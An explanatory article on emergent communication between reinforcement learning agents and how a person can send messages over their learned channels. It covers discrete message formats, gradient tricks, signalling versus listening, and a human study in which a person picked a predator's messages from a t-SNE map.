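# Sending Messages to Trained Reinforcement Learning Agents: Human-Readable Channels for Instructing Them in Real Time

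## How trained agents send messages, and how a person can join in

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes actions that led to high reward more likely. Multi-agent reinforcement learning does this with several programs, called agents, in a shared environment. Researchers often give these agents a channel, an input through which each agent receives messages from the others, and let training determine what the messages will be. Because the channel is an ordinary input, a person can also send messages through it while the agents act. Whether the agents then do what the person meant depends on the code they developed during training.

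Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*, date the use of deep neural networks for this to 2016 and 2017. Before then, most researchers fixed the messages by hand or kept the tasks very small. Talking to people was part of the ambition: Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Language*, reviewed 181 publications and name communication between agents and humans as a fundamental goal of the field. The experiments mostly stayed some way off it. Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026), in *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*, list 34 main studies, and only three of them put the agents in an interactive environment. The rest used guessing games in which one agent describes an object and another picks it out or reconstructs it. (The survey favours work on the structure of the codes, so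 the true share is probably higher.)

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* that much of the interest has since moved to large language models, which can already use English. But *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes codes learned from reward as the main trend where deep reinforcement learning agents learn to communicate, and *Beyond tokens* (2026) treats the internal vectors that language models now pass to each other as a counterpart to these codes.

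### Two hunters on a grid

For example, two hunters share a five-by-five grid with a wandering deer. Each hunter sees its own cell and the cells around it, but not the other hunter. Both receive one point when they stand next to the deer at the same time, and nothing otherwise.

Each hunter has a policy, a trained function that turns its observations and the messages it receives into a move. In practice, the policy is a neural network. The hunters train by self-play, meaning they practise only with copies of themselves or with other agents in training. Often both hunters run the same network and behave differently only because they see different things.

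Agents have a reason to communicate when each sees only part of the situation, a condition called partial observability. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, go further and say that agents have an incentive to communicate only when there are several of them and they face partial observability. One of their test problems was an old riddle, which Zaiem and Bennequin (2019) retell in *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each day a warden picks one of a hundred prisoners at random and puts him in a room with a light bulb, which he may switch on or off. While there, he may also declare that every prisoner has now been in the room. If he is right, they all go free, and if he is wrong, they all die. Each prisoner knows almost nothing alone, but together they know enough to solve the problem,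 and they can use the bulb to pass on one bit at a time.

The standard mathematical frame is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process: several agents choose their actions separately, each from a partial view, towards one common reward. In the version with communication that Chen and colleagues write out, one time step for hunter $i$ runs like this:

1. **Observe.** The hunter receives its partial view $o_i$, say "deer to the north-east". It also keeps an internal memory $h_i$ of earlier steps.
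2. **Send.** Its network computes a message $m_i = f_i(o_i, h_i)$.
3. **Receive.** The messages from the other hunters arrive, and a function $g_i$ combines them into one summary, $c_i = g_i(\{m_j\})$, by averaging them, for example, or setting them side by side.
4. **Act.** The policy draws a move from $\pi_i(o_i, c_i)$.

The environment then moves from state $s$ to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$, where $a$ is the list of all the hunters' moves, and gives a reward $R(s, a)$. Systems differ in when the third step happens. In Foerster and colleagues' design, an agent at step $t$ reads what the others sent at step $t-1$, so a message sent at step 7 cannot affect a partner's move until step 8.

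### Why a token means nothing before training

Neither $P$ nor $R$ includes the messages, so they do not directly affect the deer or the score. A message can earn reward only by changing what another hunter does, which makes it hard for a code to get started. *Learning Translations* (2024) points out that sending brings no reward unless the listener can already use the information, and the listener cannot learn to use it until someone sends informative messages. Foerster and colleagues add that a sender will learn to stop sending a useful message if it goes unheeded.

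It also makes the finished code arbitrary. Suppose the channel carries one token per step, drawn from a finite set called the vocabulary, and the hunters use a vocabulary of four tokens for the four quarters of the grid. If we swap tokens 1 and 2 in both the sender's and the receiver's networks, every hunt goes exactly as before and earns the same rewards. There are $4! = 24$ such codes, all equally good, and chance in training decides which one a team ends up with. If two teams each settle on one of the 24 at random, their codes match completely one time in 24, and on average only one of the four tokens has the same meaning in both. A hunter moved to the other team would therefore go to the wrong quarter three times out of four on average.

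Chen and colleagues report that teams trained separately could not follow each other's codes when paired zero-shot (with no practice together). Even within one team, the code may vary. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes a game in which one agent held a fruit, the other held two tools, and the pair had to pick the better tool for the fruit. The agents used different codes for the same meanings depending on which of them held the fruit. In *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), foraging agents send one of four integers per step. Each agent has its own table that converts an incoming integer into a vector of 16 learned numbers, so each interprets "2" in its own way.

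A person who wants to use such a code therefore has to find out what the tokens do, and the obvious guess can be badly wrong. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a study in which two agents had learned to tell each other which of two photographs was the target. The agents were probably using their tokens to compare shallow visual properties of the two images, not to name things like dogs and cars, because they did nearly as well when the researchers replaced the photographs with random noise. One remedy is grounding, which ties messages to meanings that people already share, usually by adding labelled examples to the training.

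### What a message looks like

If a hunter is to report in which of the 25 cells it saw the deer, the designer can choose between four formats.

| Format | Possible messages | The 25 cells | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous vector | No fixed limit | A few real numbers, such as (0.31, −1.20, 0.07) | Almost nothing without a translator |
| One-hot message | As many as the vector has places | 25 places, a single 1 and 24 zeros | A number to look up in a list |
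| Bit-string message | $2^b$ for $b$ bits | 5 bits, which give 32 messages | A number to look up; the single bits need not mean anything |
| Prototype token | As many as there are learned vectors | 25 learned vectors | A number to look up, and distances that may group related meanings |

CommNet, an early system from 2016, used continuous vectors as messages, giving each agent the average of the other agents' internal activations. Lazaridou and Baroni observe that such a vector is in effect another layer of a larger network, so the team becomes a single network with access to its own parts. This helps training but makes it hard for a person to join in, because there is no list of messages to learn and no obvious way to compose a new one.

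With one-hot messages the list exists, but it has no order. Any two tokens are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so "deer in cell 7" is no closer to "cell 8" than to the far corner. Still, *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces* (2021) proves that one-hot tokens are a locally optimal defence against Gaussian noise on the channel if all tokens are equally common and only the exact token earns reward. It also gives three-token counterexamples in which other layouts earn more when either condition fails. Neither condition holds for the hunters, because deer favour some places over others and a partner who arrives one cell off can still make up the distance.

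Prototype tokens suit that situation better. The network learns a finite set of vectors and sends the one nearest to what it has computed. *On the Role of Emergent Communication for Social Learning* (2023) compares these tokens to word embeddings, the vectors that language software uses to place related words near each other. The paper ranks continuous messages highest for how much information they can carry and lowest for readability.

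Bit-strings are compact because, as Foerster and colleagues note, their length grows only with the logarithm of the number of messages. But they may be hard for a person to learn, since ten bits already give 1,024 messages. The early experiments used few symbols, with one bit for the light bulb and up to 100 symbols in the first picture games. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, found that discrete messages from a small vocabulary can perform about as well as continuous ones. Some designers string tokens together instead of enlarging the vocabulary. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a 2017 study in which the agents' "word" for pizza was 5261 2250 5211, where the first number marked food and the second baked food.

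### Training through a discrete choice

Neural networks learn by gradients, which measure how the result would change if each number in the network moved a little. Training shifts the numbers in the direction that helps. If agents send continuous messages, gradients can pass from the receiver's mistake back through the channel into the sender, so training can also improve the sender's messages. This fails when the sender has to choose a token. The sender computes a score for each token and sends the one with the highest score (the arg max). A slight change in a score almost never changes which token is sent, so the gradient is nearly always zero. Where the choice does change, the output jumps and the gradient is undefined.

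One solution is to train the sender without passing a gradient through the channel. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, treats the token as an ordinary action and makes it more likely after a good reward. It is simple, but the sender's only feedback is the reward for the whole hunt, which doesn't show how to improve the message.

Foerster and colleagues proposed and compared two approaches. In the first, RIAL, each agent learns the value of each message from reward alone. In the second, DIAL, the agents exchange real numbers with added noise during training, so that gradients can pass between them. After training, they send a single bit instead, 1 if the number is above zero and 0 otherwise. The noise was essential for good performance. On a three-prisoner version of the light-bulb riddle, Zaiem and Bennequin report that DIAL reached the best possible score after about 1,000 episodes, compared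 with about 20,000 for an earlier method without gradients between agents. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the gradients don't account for all of the twentyfold difference.

For one-hot messages the usual tool is the Gumbel-softmax approximation, which *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) introduced. It has two parts, and *Generalized Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator for Generic Discrete Random Variables* (2020) sets out the recipe. First, move the randomness out of the choice. For each token $j$ with probability $\pi_j$, draw a number $u_j$ uniformly between 0 and 1, compute $g_j = -\log(-\log u_j)$, and pick the token with the largest $\log \pi_j + g_j$. This gives each token exactly its probability $\pi_j$. Second, replace the hard pick with a soft one,

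$$x_j = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((\log \pi_k + g_k)/\tau\big)},$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature that the designer sets.

Say a hunter gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the uniform draws are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3. The sums $\log \pi_j + g_j$ are −0.61, 0.30 and −1.80, so the second token wins. At $\tau = 1$ the soft version is (0.27, 0.65, 0.08), and a small change in any sum changes every entry. At $\tau = 0.1$ it is (0.0001, 0.9999, 0.0000), which is almost one-hot. Higher temperatures therefore give smoother gradients but blurrier messages. The common "straight-through" variant sends the hard token but computes the gradient as if it had sent the soft one. Of the 34 studies listed by Bailey and colleagues, 16 used that variant and 11 used REINFORCE.

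All this machinery is used only during training. Once the hunters are trained, the sender emits plain tokens, and a person can send the same tokens over the channel.

### Signalling without listening

A team of agents trained with a channel may still not use it. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling from positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically dependent on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if at least one message $m$ changes its behaviour, meaning that the course of action that follows from $\pi(o, m)$ differs from the one that follows from $\pi(o, \mathbf{0})$, where $\mathbf{0}$ is an all-zero message.

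A token can easily indicate what its sender will do without affecting the agent that receives it. Suppose hunter A sends token 3 whenever it is about to step north, but hunter B's network gives the channel no weight after training. A person reading the log would be correct to write "3 means going north" in the dictionary, but sending token 3 to hunter B would not change its behavior.

Lowe and colleagues produced this failure in real agents. Two agents played one-round games with payoffs that changed every round, and could exchange messages before they moved. When each agent had two possible moves, the link between its message and its own next move (measured as mutual information, which is zero when there is no link) was 0.202. The researchers then made communication impossible by replacing every message with a random one before it arrived, and the link was still 0.198. It fell to 0.028 when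 separate networks produced the messages and moves. In a shared network, the inner layers sort situations by the move the agent will make, and the message output reflects that sorting as a by-product. The messages were redundant anyway, since both agents could see all the payoffs. The games are tiny, and the researchers do not claim that the failure is frequent, only that it could arise wherever messages and moves share layers, which is a common design.

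Listening is the property that matters for a person on the channel. Signalling helps by giving the person examples of what to send. If agents listen but their partner signals nothing consistent, a person might still be able to steer them, but would have to discover how by experiment. The person or an experimenter would insert messages in place of the trained sender's and measure whether the receiver's action changes.

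### Reporting, stating a goal, commanding

A person using the hunters' channel can take an agent's place and report an observation, such as "The deer is in the north-east corner", which leaves the hunter to decide what to do. The person can also set a goal but leave the route open, as in "Meet at the north-east corner", or command an action, as in "Step north".

Older agent languages marked such differences explicitly. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) describes AGENT0, an early agent programming language with one message type for informing another agent of a fact, one for requesting an action and one for withdrawing a request. Learned tokens carry no such label. If a hunter always walks towards the deer, "deer to the north" and "step north" produce the same step, and nobody can tell from that step which the token means.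 The difference shows when the hunter has a reason to do something else. If a wall blocks the way north, for example, a hunter that treats the token as a report will walk round the wall, and one that treats it as a command will bump into the wall.

Training usually determines what a person can use the channel for. In *Learning to cooperate* (2020), one agent sees the target cell on a grid and sends a single symbol to a second agent, which has to walk to that cell. A person who took the sender's place could do little more than state goals. *Mastering emergent language* (2019) comes closer to letting a person give commands. In it, a trained guide steers a learner with discrete messages. The researchers worked out how messages matched movements, then wrote sequences of messages describing paths and had the learner follow them. They fixed the paths beforehand, so this was closer to running a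 script than to reacting to what the learner did.

### What "real time" asks of each side

At every step, each agent's policy must turn its current inputs into a move, whether or not a person has written anything. Its network no longer changes, so it cannot learn the person's habits during the interaction. A message that should matter for more than one step must be kept in the policy's internal memory or remain visible in the environment. In *Learning to cooperate*, for example, the symbol stays in the receiver's view until the end of the episode.

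The person has to see the situation, choose a token and send it before the situation changes, which gets harder the faster the agents act. If the hunters took ten steps a second and the person needed one second to look and press a key, a report of the deer's position would be ten steps old on arrival, and on a five-by-five grid the deer could be anywhere. A goal such as "north-east corner" would still be useful, but commands to take single steps would arrive too late. Those commands would work well enough in a game that pauses for the person's turn.

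A designer also has to decide what the channel carries between the person's messages. The hunters received a token at every step of training, so they may never have encountered silence. Lowe and colleagues warn that setting messages to zero can make a network fail even where the messages held no useful information. A designer can repeat the person's last token, let the trained sender continue until the person overrides it, or include gaps in the training. A script avoids this problem because it can supply the right token at every step. Success with scripted messages therefore shows that the agents respond to the code, but not whether a person could keep up with it.

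## Choosing an agent's messages from a map of what it sees

Perhaps the simplest way for a person to join a trained team is to take over one agent's side of the channel and send what that agent would have sent. In 2021 Li and colleagues had a person do this in a team of agents that used four-bit messages. The bits had no agreed meaning, and the person didn't have to learn one, because a chart showed which message to send. It plotted situations the agents had met before, coloured by the message they had sent in each. The person's team scored slightly lower than a team of agents alone, but higher than a team in which one agent sent random messages.

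How much this reveals about the code depends on how a message affects the other agents. In this system, a message is only one of several things that influence their moves.

### From a view to a message

All the agents run the same networks. At each step, an observation encoder turns agent $i$'s raw view $o_i$ into a vector $e_i$. A message encoder turns $e_i$ into a list of message scores, $\mu_i$. An attention encoder turns $e_i$ into a second vector, $c_i$, which helps determine how much weight each message gets.

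The scores then become a discrete message. For one-hot messages with $b$ places, the network produces $b$ scores and the highest one wins. For a bit-string of $b$ bits it produces $2b$ scores, two for each bit, and bit $k$ is 1 if the first score of its pair is the higher:

$$m_{ik} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mu_{i,k} > \mu_{i,k+b} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose four pairs have first scores (0.9, −0.2, 1.4, 0.1) and second scores (0.3, 0.5, −0.6, 0.2). The message is 1010. The scores in the last pair differ by only 0.1, so a slightly different view might have produced 1011.

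Scoring the bits separately keeps the network small. *Simultaneous Policy and Discrete Communication Learning for Multi-Agent Cooperation* points out that existing methods needed an output that grew exponentially with the number of bits. With 32 bits, scoring every possible message would require more than four billion scores, while Li and colleagues' network needs 64.

### What a receiver gets

Each agent broadcasts its message to the whole team. The receivers do not treat all messages equally. Receiver $i$ computes a score for every agent $j$, including itself, and converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1:

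$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}, \quad \text{where } s_{ij} = c_j^{\top} W c_i.$$

Here $W$ is a matrix of learned numbers. Scores of 1.39, 1.10, 0.69 and 0, for example, give weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The receiver then adds up the messages in proportion to their weights, $m_{\text{aggr},i} = \sum_j w_{ij} m_j$. If agent A is the receiver, the sum might look like this:

| Sender | Weight | Message | Contribution |
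|---|---|---|---|
| A (itself) | 0.4 | 1010 | (0.4, 0, 0.4, 0) |
| B | 0.3 | 0110 | (0, 0.3, 0.3, 0) |
| C | 0.2 | 1001 | (0.2, 0, 0, 0.2) |
| D | 0.1 | 0011 | (0, 0, 0.1, 0.1) |
| Total | 1.0 | | (0.6, 0.3, 0.8, 0.3) |

If B changes its first bit from 0 to 1, the first number in the total rises from 0.6 to 0.9. If D makes the same change, it rises only to 0.7. Each changed bit shifts one number by the sender's weight. Each receiver computes its own weights, so the same change from B might shift A's total a lot and C's very little.

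Adding up the messages also loses information. The second and fourth numbers are both 0.3, but the second comes from B alone and the fourth from C and D together. A never gets the four messages separately, but it does get the four weights, which may help it work out who sent what.

Finally, the policy computes a move from the agent's encoded view $e_i$, its attention weights, its own message scores $\mu_i$ before rounding, and the weighted sum of the messages.

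Li and colleagues feed an agent its own unrounded message scores because the arg max that selects a message blocks gradients. They use this and other shortcuts to carry gradients around the arg max, instead of a soft approximation such as Gumbel-softmax. As the equations are written, the message encoder receives gradients only through the sender's own move, which the paper does not discuss. Training therefore does not directly correct a message that misleads a teammate. The teammate has to learn to use whatever the scores happen to encode.

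So a message may reflect its sender's next move more than where the prey are. Lowe and colleagues' agents had a similar layout, and their messages corresponded to their own next moves even when nobody could receive them. Li and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict an agent's move from its message. The predictions were most accurate with continuous messages and long bit-strings, and least accurate with one-hot messages.

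### The hunt

The human test used Predator-Prey, a larger game similar to the deer hunt. The networks control four predators that chase four prey on a seven-by-seven grid. The prey flee according to fixed rules with some randomness. A capture earns 10 points and requires at least two predators in cells next to the prey. An attempt by a lone predator subtracts 0.5 points, and every step subtracts 0.1. An episode lasts 50 steps.

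A predator can see two cells in each direction. Li and colleagues removed its teammates from this view, so a predator beside a prey cannot see whether a partner is there to help. The penalty for attempting a capture without a partner is small. Ignoring the time it takes, an attempt raises the expected score whenever the chance that a partner is in place exceeds about 5 per cent (0.5 divided by 10.5). Predators that communicate badly can therefore still score fairly well, which matters when interpreting the human test.

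Li and colleagues compared the communicating teams, whose predators could not see each other, with two kinds of team that had no channel. In one, the predators could see each other, and in the other they could not. Every communicating team scored between the two. They say that all the discrete formats beat the team that could neither see teammates nor communicate "by a large margin".

### How many messages a team needs

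Li and colleagues compared continuous, bit-string and one-hot messages in Predator-Prey, Pulling Levers and Multi-Walker, averaging each result over five training runs. In each round of Pulling Levers, the program draws five agents at random from a pool of 20 or 100. Each agent knows only its own number and must pick one of five levers, and the reward is the share of levers that at least one agent pulls. Choosing at random earns about 0.67 on average. In Multi-Walker, three two-legged robots carry a long package between them and receive a large penalty if a robot or the package falls. Li and colleagues removed the robots' distance sensors and their information about neighbours, so the robots could get this information only through messages.

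| Task | How the formats compared | Effect of a larger vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling Levers | Continuous best; 32-bit strings the best discrete format | Mostly helped, but one-hot messages got worse beyond 128 tokens |
| Predator-Prey | Continuous best; 32-bit strings about level with it | Helped, up to a limit |
| Multi-Walker | Continuous and one-hot about level; bit-strings worse | Hurt bit-strings; 32 tokens were best for one-hot, and 256 did worse than no channel |

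The results are fairly encouraging for designers who want people to be able to send messages with a small vocabulary. In Pulling Levers, the one-hot vocabularies did nearly as well as the other formats. In Multi-Walker, 32 one-hot tokens worked about as well as continuous vectors. In Predator-Prey, one-hot messages did slightly better than bit-strings with the same number of possible messages.

The weighted sum probably explains that last result. With one-hot messages, each position in the sum holds the total weight of the agents that sent the corresponding token, so different tokens stay separate. With bit-strings, different messages overlap in the same few positions, as in the example above.

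Li and colleagues conclude that overly large message sizes make it harder for agents to learn a code, but they don't test why. With 256 one-hot tokens, some tokens may come up so rarely that receivers get little practice with them. In Multi-Walker, small movements may have kept flipping bits in the messages. The robots' views change continuously as they walk, and the more bits a message has, the more likely it is that at least one pair of scores is nearly tied. Li and colleagues do report that results varied much more between runs as the bit-strings got longer.

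They also worry that the best discrete vocabulary in Pulling Levers is too large for people. Its 32 bits allow about four billion messages, while they cite a vocabulary of roughly 20,000 words for an average native speaker of English. But a person would have to learn far fewer messages than the bits allow, because an agent in this game observes only its own number, and the same number always produces the same message. A trained pool of 20 agents therefore uses at most 20 messages, however many bits each message has. The extra bits cannot carry extra facts, but they may help by making the sums easier to tell apart.

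Outside reinforcement learning, larger vocabularies have helped agents that did not train together, a situation closer to that of a person instructing a trained agent. In *Discrete Messages Improve Communication Efficiency among Isolated Intelligent Agents*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of networks to describe and reconstruct images, then paired the speaker from one with the listener from another. Errors tended to fall as the vocabulary grew and as each message contained more tokens. With 32 tokens per message, average errors on three image collections were 3.7 to 32.1 per cent lower than with vectors from an ordinary continuous model, although a more sophisticated continuous model did better still. The listeners only had to reconstruct images, not act on them while the situation changed.

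A more recent approach, *Learning What To Say And How Precisely*, lets agents adjust the precision of each message to the task, so the designer doesn't have to fix one size in advance. This may suit the agents, but a person would probably find a short, fixed list easier to use.

Li and colleagues used four-bit strings for the human test. These give 16 messages, the smallest bit-string vocabulary they tried. Performance in Predator-Prey generally rose with message size, so this vocabulary was probably not the best one for the agents.

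### Making the map

The person's difficulty is knowing which of the 16 messages fits the predator's current view. Li and colleagues solved this problem with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), a 2008 method for plotting high-dimensional data in two dimensions.

A predator's view is a long list of numbers. For each pair of stored views, t-SNE computes a similarity $p_{ij}$, which is high for close neighbours and almost zero for everything else. It then gives every view a point $y_i$ on the page and computes the similarity of the points,

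$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \lVert y_k - y_l \rVert^2)^{-1}}.$$

The method moves the points to make $\sum p_{ij} \log (p_{ij}/q_{ij})$ as small as it can. This sum grows quickly when two similar views are placed far apart, but much less when two different views are placed close together. The resulting map usually shows separate clusters. Points in the same cluster tend to be similar views, but the sizes of the clusters and the distances between them mean very little.

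The full procedure went as follows:

1. Let the trained predators play, and store each view together with the message that the predator sent.
2. Use t-SNE to place the stored views on a page.
3. Colour each point by its message. In the actual experiment the points had text labels as well.
4. During a new episode, take the current view of the predator whose messages the person controls and mark its place on the map with a cross.
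5. The person looks at the points around the cross and sends the message that seems most likely.

For example, suppose the cross lands among twelve points, of which nine are labeled 0110, two 0111 and one 1010. The person sends 0110. The other predators receive it as if the trained network had sent it, and each adds it to its weighted sum.

The procedure works only if similar views tend to share a message. Li and colleagues report that they do, and treat this as what allows a person to communicate with the agents. But neural networks generally give similar outputs for similar inputs, so even an untrained message encoder would probably produce patches of the same colour. The patches make it possible to look up a message, but they don't establish that the agents have sorted their views into categories a person would recognise.

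### Person, network and random choice

Li and colleagues compared three ways of choosing one predator's messages. A person chose them using the map for 20 episodes, the trained network chose them for 200, and they were chosen at random for another 200. The other three predators used their trained networks throughout. The person did slightly worse than the network and better than random choice. Li and colleagues attributed the gap between the person and the network to errors in estimating the right message from the map.

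The preprint doesn't report exact average returns for this test, the number of participants, or how much practice they had. It refers only to "a human". With so few human episodes, chance could account for part of the differences. If scores varied about equally from episode to episode in all three conditions, the margin of error was about three times as wide for the person's average as for the other two.

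The differences were also small compared with the 10 points a single capture earns. The axis marks on the results chart run only from 28 to 32 points, so the three averages probably lay within a few points of each other. Even a predator that sent random messages apparently lowered its team's score by less than the value of one capture per episode. Its three teammates were still sending sensible messages, and the penalty for attempting a capture alone was small, so a person choosing one predator's messages had little room to do badly.

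The random condition also serves as an experiment with inserted messages. The team's return fell when one predator's messages became random, so the messages must have affected some agent's moves. Part of the damage may have been to the sender, because each agent's own message is included in the sum it receives. Li and colleagues also tested for positive listening by training a classifier to predict an agent's moves from the messages it received from others. The predictions improved with larger vocabularies, but this is less convincing evidence, because two predators chasing the same prey will often make related moves even if neither uses the other's messages.

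It is unclear how close the test came to real time. If the person chose a message at every step, as the trained network does, an episode required up to 50 choices and the whole test up to 1,000. Li and colleagues mention no time limit, and a grid game can pause between moves. Finding a cross on a coloured map and judging its neighbours probably takes a second or more, so a person using this method would struggle to keep up with agents that move several times a second.

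### Does a successful lookup show understanding?

Li and colleagues conclude that the procedure "shows the interpretability of discrete messaging" and offers a way to combine people and AI agents in a team. Li's doctoral thesis, *Structured cooperative multi-agent coordination* (2022), also presents the work as a study of interpretability and a method for human-agent interaction. The claim about combining people and agents is better supported than the claim about interpretability, because a person took a place on the channel without any retraining of the agents and the team kept working.

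But the person only had to match a cross to its neighbours and copy their label, which required no interpretation. The person could have done just as well if the experimenters had replaced the 16 labels with 16 meaningless shapes. A program could do the same job in a few lines by finding the stored views closest to the current one and sending the message that most of them share. It would be faster than a person and would not tire.

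The trained message encoder is a kind of classifier, since it sorts views into 16 groups. *Rgmcomm* explicitly treats communication in another system as a clustering problem, in which the agents group their observations and use the groups as messages. A person with a map approximates the encoder's sorting by eye. Someone who did this perfectly would send the same messages as the network and get the same score. They could score higher only by luck or by departing from the map.

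In defence of the claim, the same lookup would be much harder with continuous messages, because the person would have to copy a row of decimals. A map might also help someone build a dictionary of messages. They could go through the islands, notice that nearly all the views labelled 0110 have a prey to the west, and write "prey to the west" beside that message. Li and colleagues did not publish such a dictionary or test whether people could make one.

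A stronger test would ask people to predict how the other predators will respond to a message. Another, which Li and colleagues did not try, would give the person a purpose of their own. Suppose the person can see the whole grid and notices two prey in the north-east corner, out of the predator's sight. Looking up the predator's current view on the map would not give a message about these prey, so the person would have to search for stored views with prey in that direction and send the message that goes with them. The person could then use the map to make reports rather than to imitate the predator, and perhaps to draw teammates to a chosen place.

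### The part of the signal that the person does not control

A person who uses the map this way chooses only the message $m_j$. The predator's network still computes the attention vector $c_j$ from what the predator really sees, and other agents use $c_j$ to weight the message. In the earlier example, a person who sends B's messages can shift each number in A's total by at most 0.3, and a person who sends D's messages by at most 0.1. If the predator has no prey in view, its teammates may have learned to give its messages a low weight, and they would then largely ignore a report about prey elsewhere. They would also receive the message for one situation with the attention vector for another, a combination that never occurred in training.

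Each policy receives the weights as a separate input, and the weights depend on every agent's view. If predators next to a prey tend to attract high weights, for example, a high weight is a hint about where to go, even without the message. Besides the discrete messages, the agents therefore have a continuous communication channel that a person cannot use and the map does not show.

Li and colleagues' results suggest that this second line matters. In one Predator-Prey experiment, giving every agent the same weight, 0.25, hurt teams with discrete messages much more than teams with continuous ones. They suggest that continuous messages can make up for the missing weights, but discrete messages have too little capacity. A sender with a continuous channel can presumably strengthen or weaken its message by scaling the numbers, but a bit can only be 0 or 1. With equal weights, the four messages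 in the earlier example would add up to (0.5, 0.25, 0.75, 0.5), which is just the fraction of agents that set each bit.

So the test may have overstated the person's contribution, because trained agents sent most of the messages and a trained network helped set the attention weights on the person's own messages. A clearer test would compare the same choices with those weights held equal, or let the person set the weight as well as the message.

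The messages themselves also offer little help to a person who wants to go beyond the stored cases. Training did nothing to keep the messages for similar situations close together, so 0110 and 0111 may belong to islands with nothing in common, even though they differ in only one bit. A person has to learn all 16 messages one by one or look them up every time. In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) later asked people to learn their agents' tokens and found that tokens based on learned prototypes were easier to learn than one-hot tokens.

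## Tokens arranged by meaning, and messages the agents have never met

If similar messages had similar meanings, a person who knew some of an agent's tokens could guess the rest, and an agent might handle a message it had never received. *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, which Mycal Tucker and six colleagues presented in 2021, explores whether training can produce such a channel. The researchers let agents learn how far apart their tokens should be. They then sent the trained agents messages from outside the vocabulary, including blends of two tokens and captions people had written.

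### The prototype layer

The sender first picks a token as it would on a one-hot channel. Its network scores $z$ tokens, and the hard choice gives a one-hot vector $d$, with the Gumbel-softmax approximation supplying the gradient. The prototype layer then multiplies $d$ by a learned matrix $T$, which has one row per token and one column for each of the $c$ numbers that the channel carries:

$$t = d\,T.$$

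Since $d$ contains a single 1, the multiplication selects one row of $T$. Suppose the rows for three tokens are (0.1, 0.9), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.3). If the sender picks the second token, then $d = (0, 1, 0)$ and the receiver gets (0.8, 0.2). The receiver would have gotten nearly the same numbers from the third token, and very different ones from the first.

Training adjusts the rows of $T$ along with the rest of the network, so the tokens can move closer together or farther apart. After training, the rows stay fixed, and the sender can send only those $z$ vectors. The size of the vocabulary no longer depends on the width of the channel. For example, a channel of three numbers can carry nine different prototype tokens, whereas it would allow only three one-hot tokens.

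A designer can also write the rows by hand and keep them fixed during training, which the researchers call "lexicon-setting". This determines where the tokens lie but not what the agents use them for, so people can know the meanings in advance only if the designer also uses labelled examples.

### When one-hot tokens are the best choice

The case for movable tokens starts from a simple game in which a speaker sends a token, random noise shifts each of its numbers, and a listener guesses which token was sent. Every number in a token must lie between 0 and 1, so the speaker can't make the noise negligible by using larger numbers.

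Suppose the channel has as many numbers as there are tokens, all tokens are equally common, only the exact token earns reward, and the noise is Gaussian. The researchers derive that the best tokens under these assumptions are those that maximize the total squared distance between them, $\sum_{i \neq j} \lVert t_i - t_j \rVert^2$. One-hot tokens are a local maximum of this sum, so no small shift in the tokens increases it.

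A larger change sometimes does. Among the four tokens 0000, 1100, 1011 and 0111, two of the six pairs are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, like one-hot tokens, and the other four are $\sqrt{3}$ apart. So one-hot vectors are not the best layout for four tokens, even when all the assumptions hold.

The assumptions often fail. For example, landmarks A and B might be side by side and C far away, so that confusing A with B loses no reward but confusing either with C loses all of it. One-hot tokens are all equally far apart, so they guard against confusing A with B as much as against confusing either with C. If A and B instead share the token (1, 1, 0) and C gets (0, 0, 1), the distance to C grows from 1.41 to 1.73. In 100,000 simulated rounds, the average reward was 0.91 with the one-hot layout and 0.96 with the shared one. If confusing A with B did lose a little reward, a good layout might keep their tokens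 close together without merging them.

How often each token is used also affects the layout. In a second example, two tokens each come up 49.9 per cent of the time and a third only 0.2 per cent, and every error carries the same penalty. The better layout puts the two common tokens at opposite corners, (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and the rare one in the middle, where the listener will often misread it. This earned 0.96, against 0.92 for one-hot tokens. A large distance between learned tokens therefore doesn't necessarily mean a large difference in meaning, since the tokens may just be common.

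The layer also doesn't guarantee that neighbouring tokens have related meanings. Whether they do depends heavily on the reward, as *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) proved for two common games. In one, the listener picks the target from a set of randomly drawn candidates. With two candidates and two messages, a listener can be right 75 per cent of the time as long as each message covers half of the possible targets. It makes no difference which half, so a message could cover a random mix of unrelated targets and still be part of an optimal code.

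In the other game, the listener has to reproduce the target and loses more reward the further off it is. Under mild assumptions, every optimal code for this game groups similar things under the same message. Ben Zion and colleagues prove a related result for neighbouring messages, which holds if the listener's output changes slowly as the message changes. They tested both games on pictures of shapes. Distances between messages correlated with distances between pictures at 0.34 in the reproduction game and 0.09 in the picking game, although the agents trained to pick were much better at picking. A direct test of whether nearby messages had nearby meanings was inconclusive.

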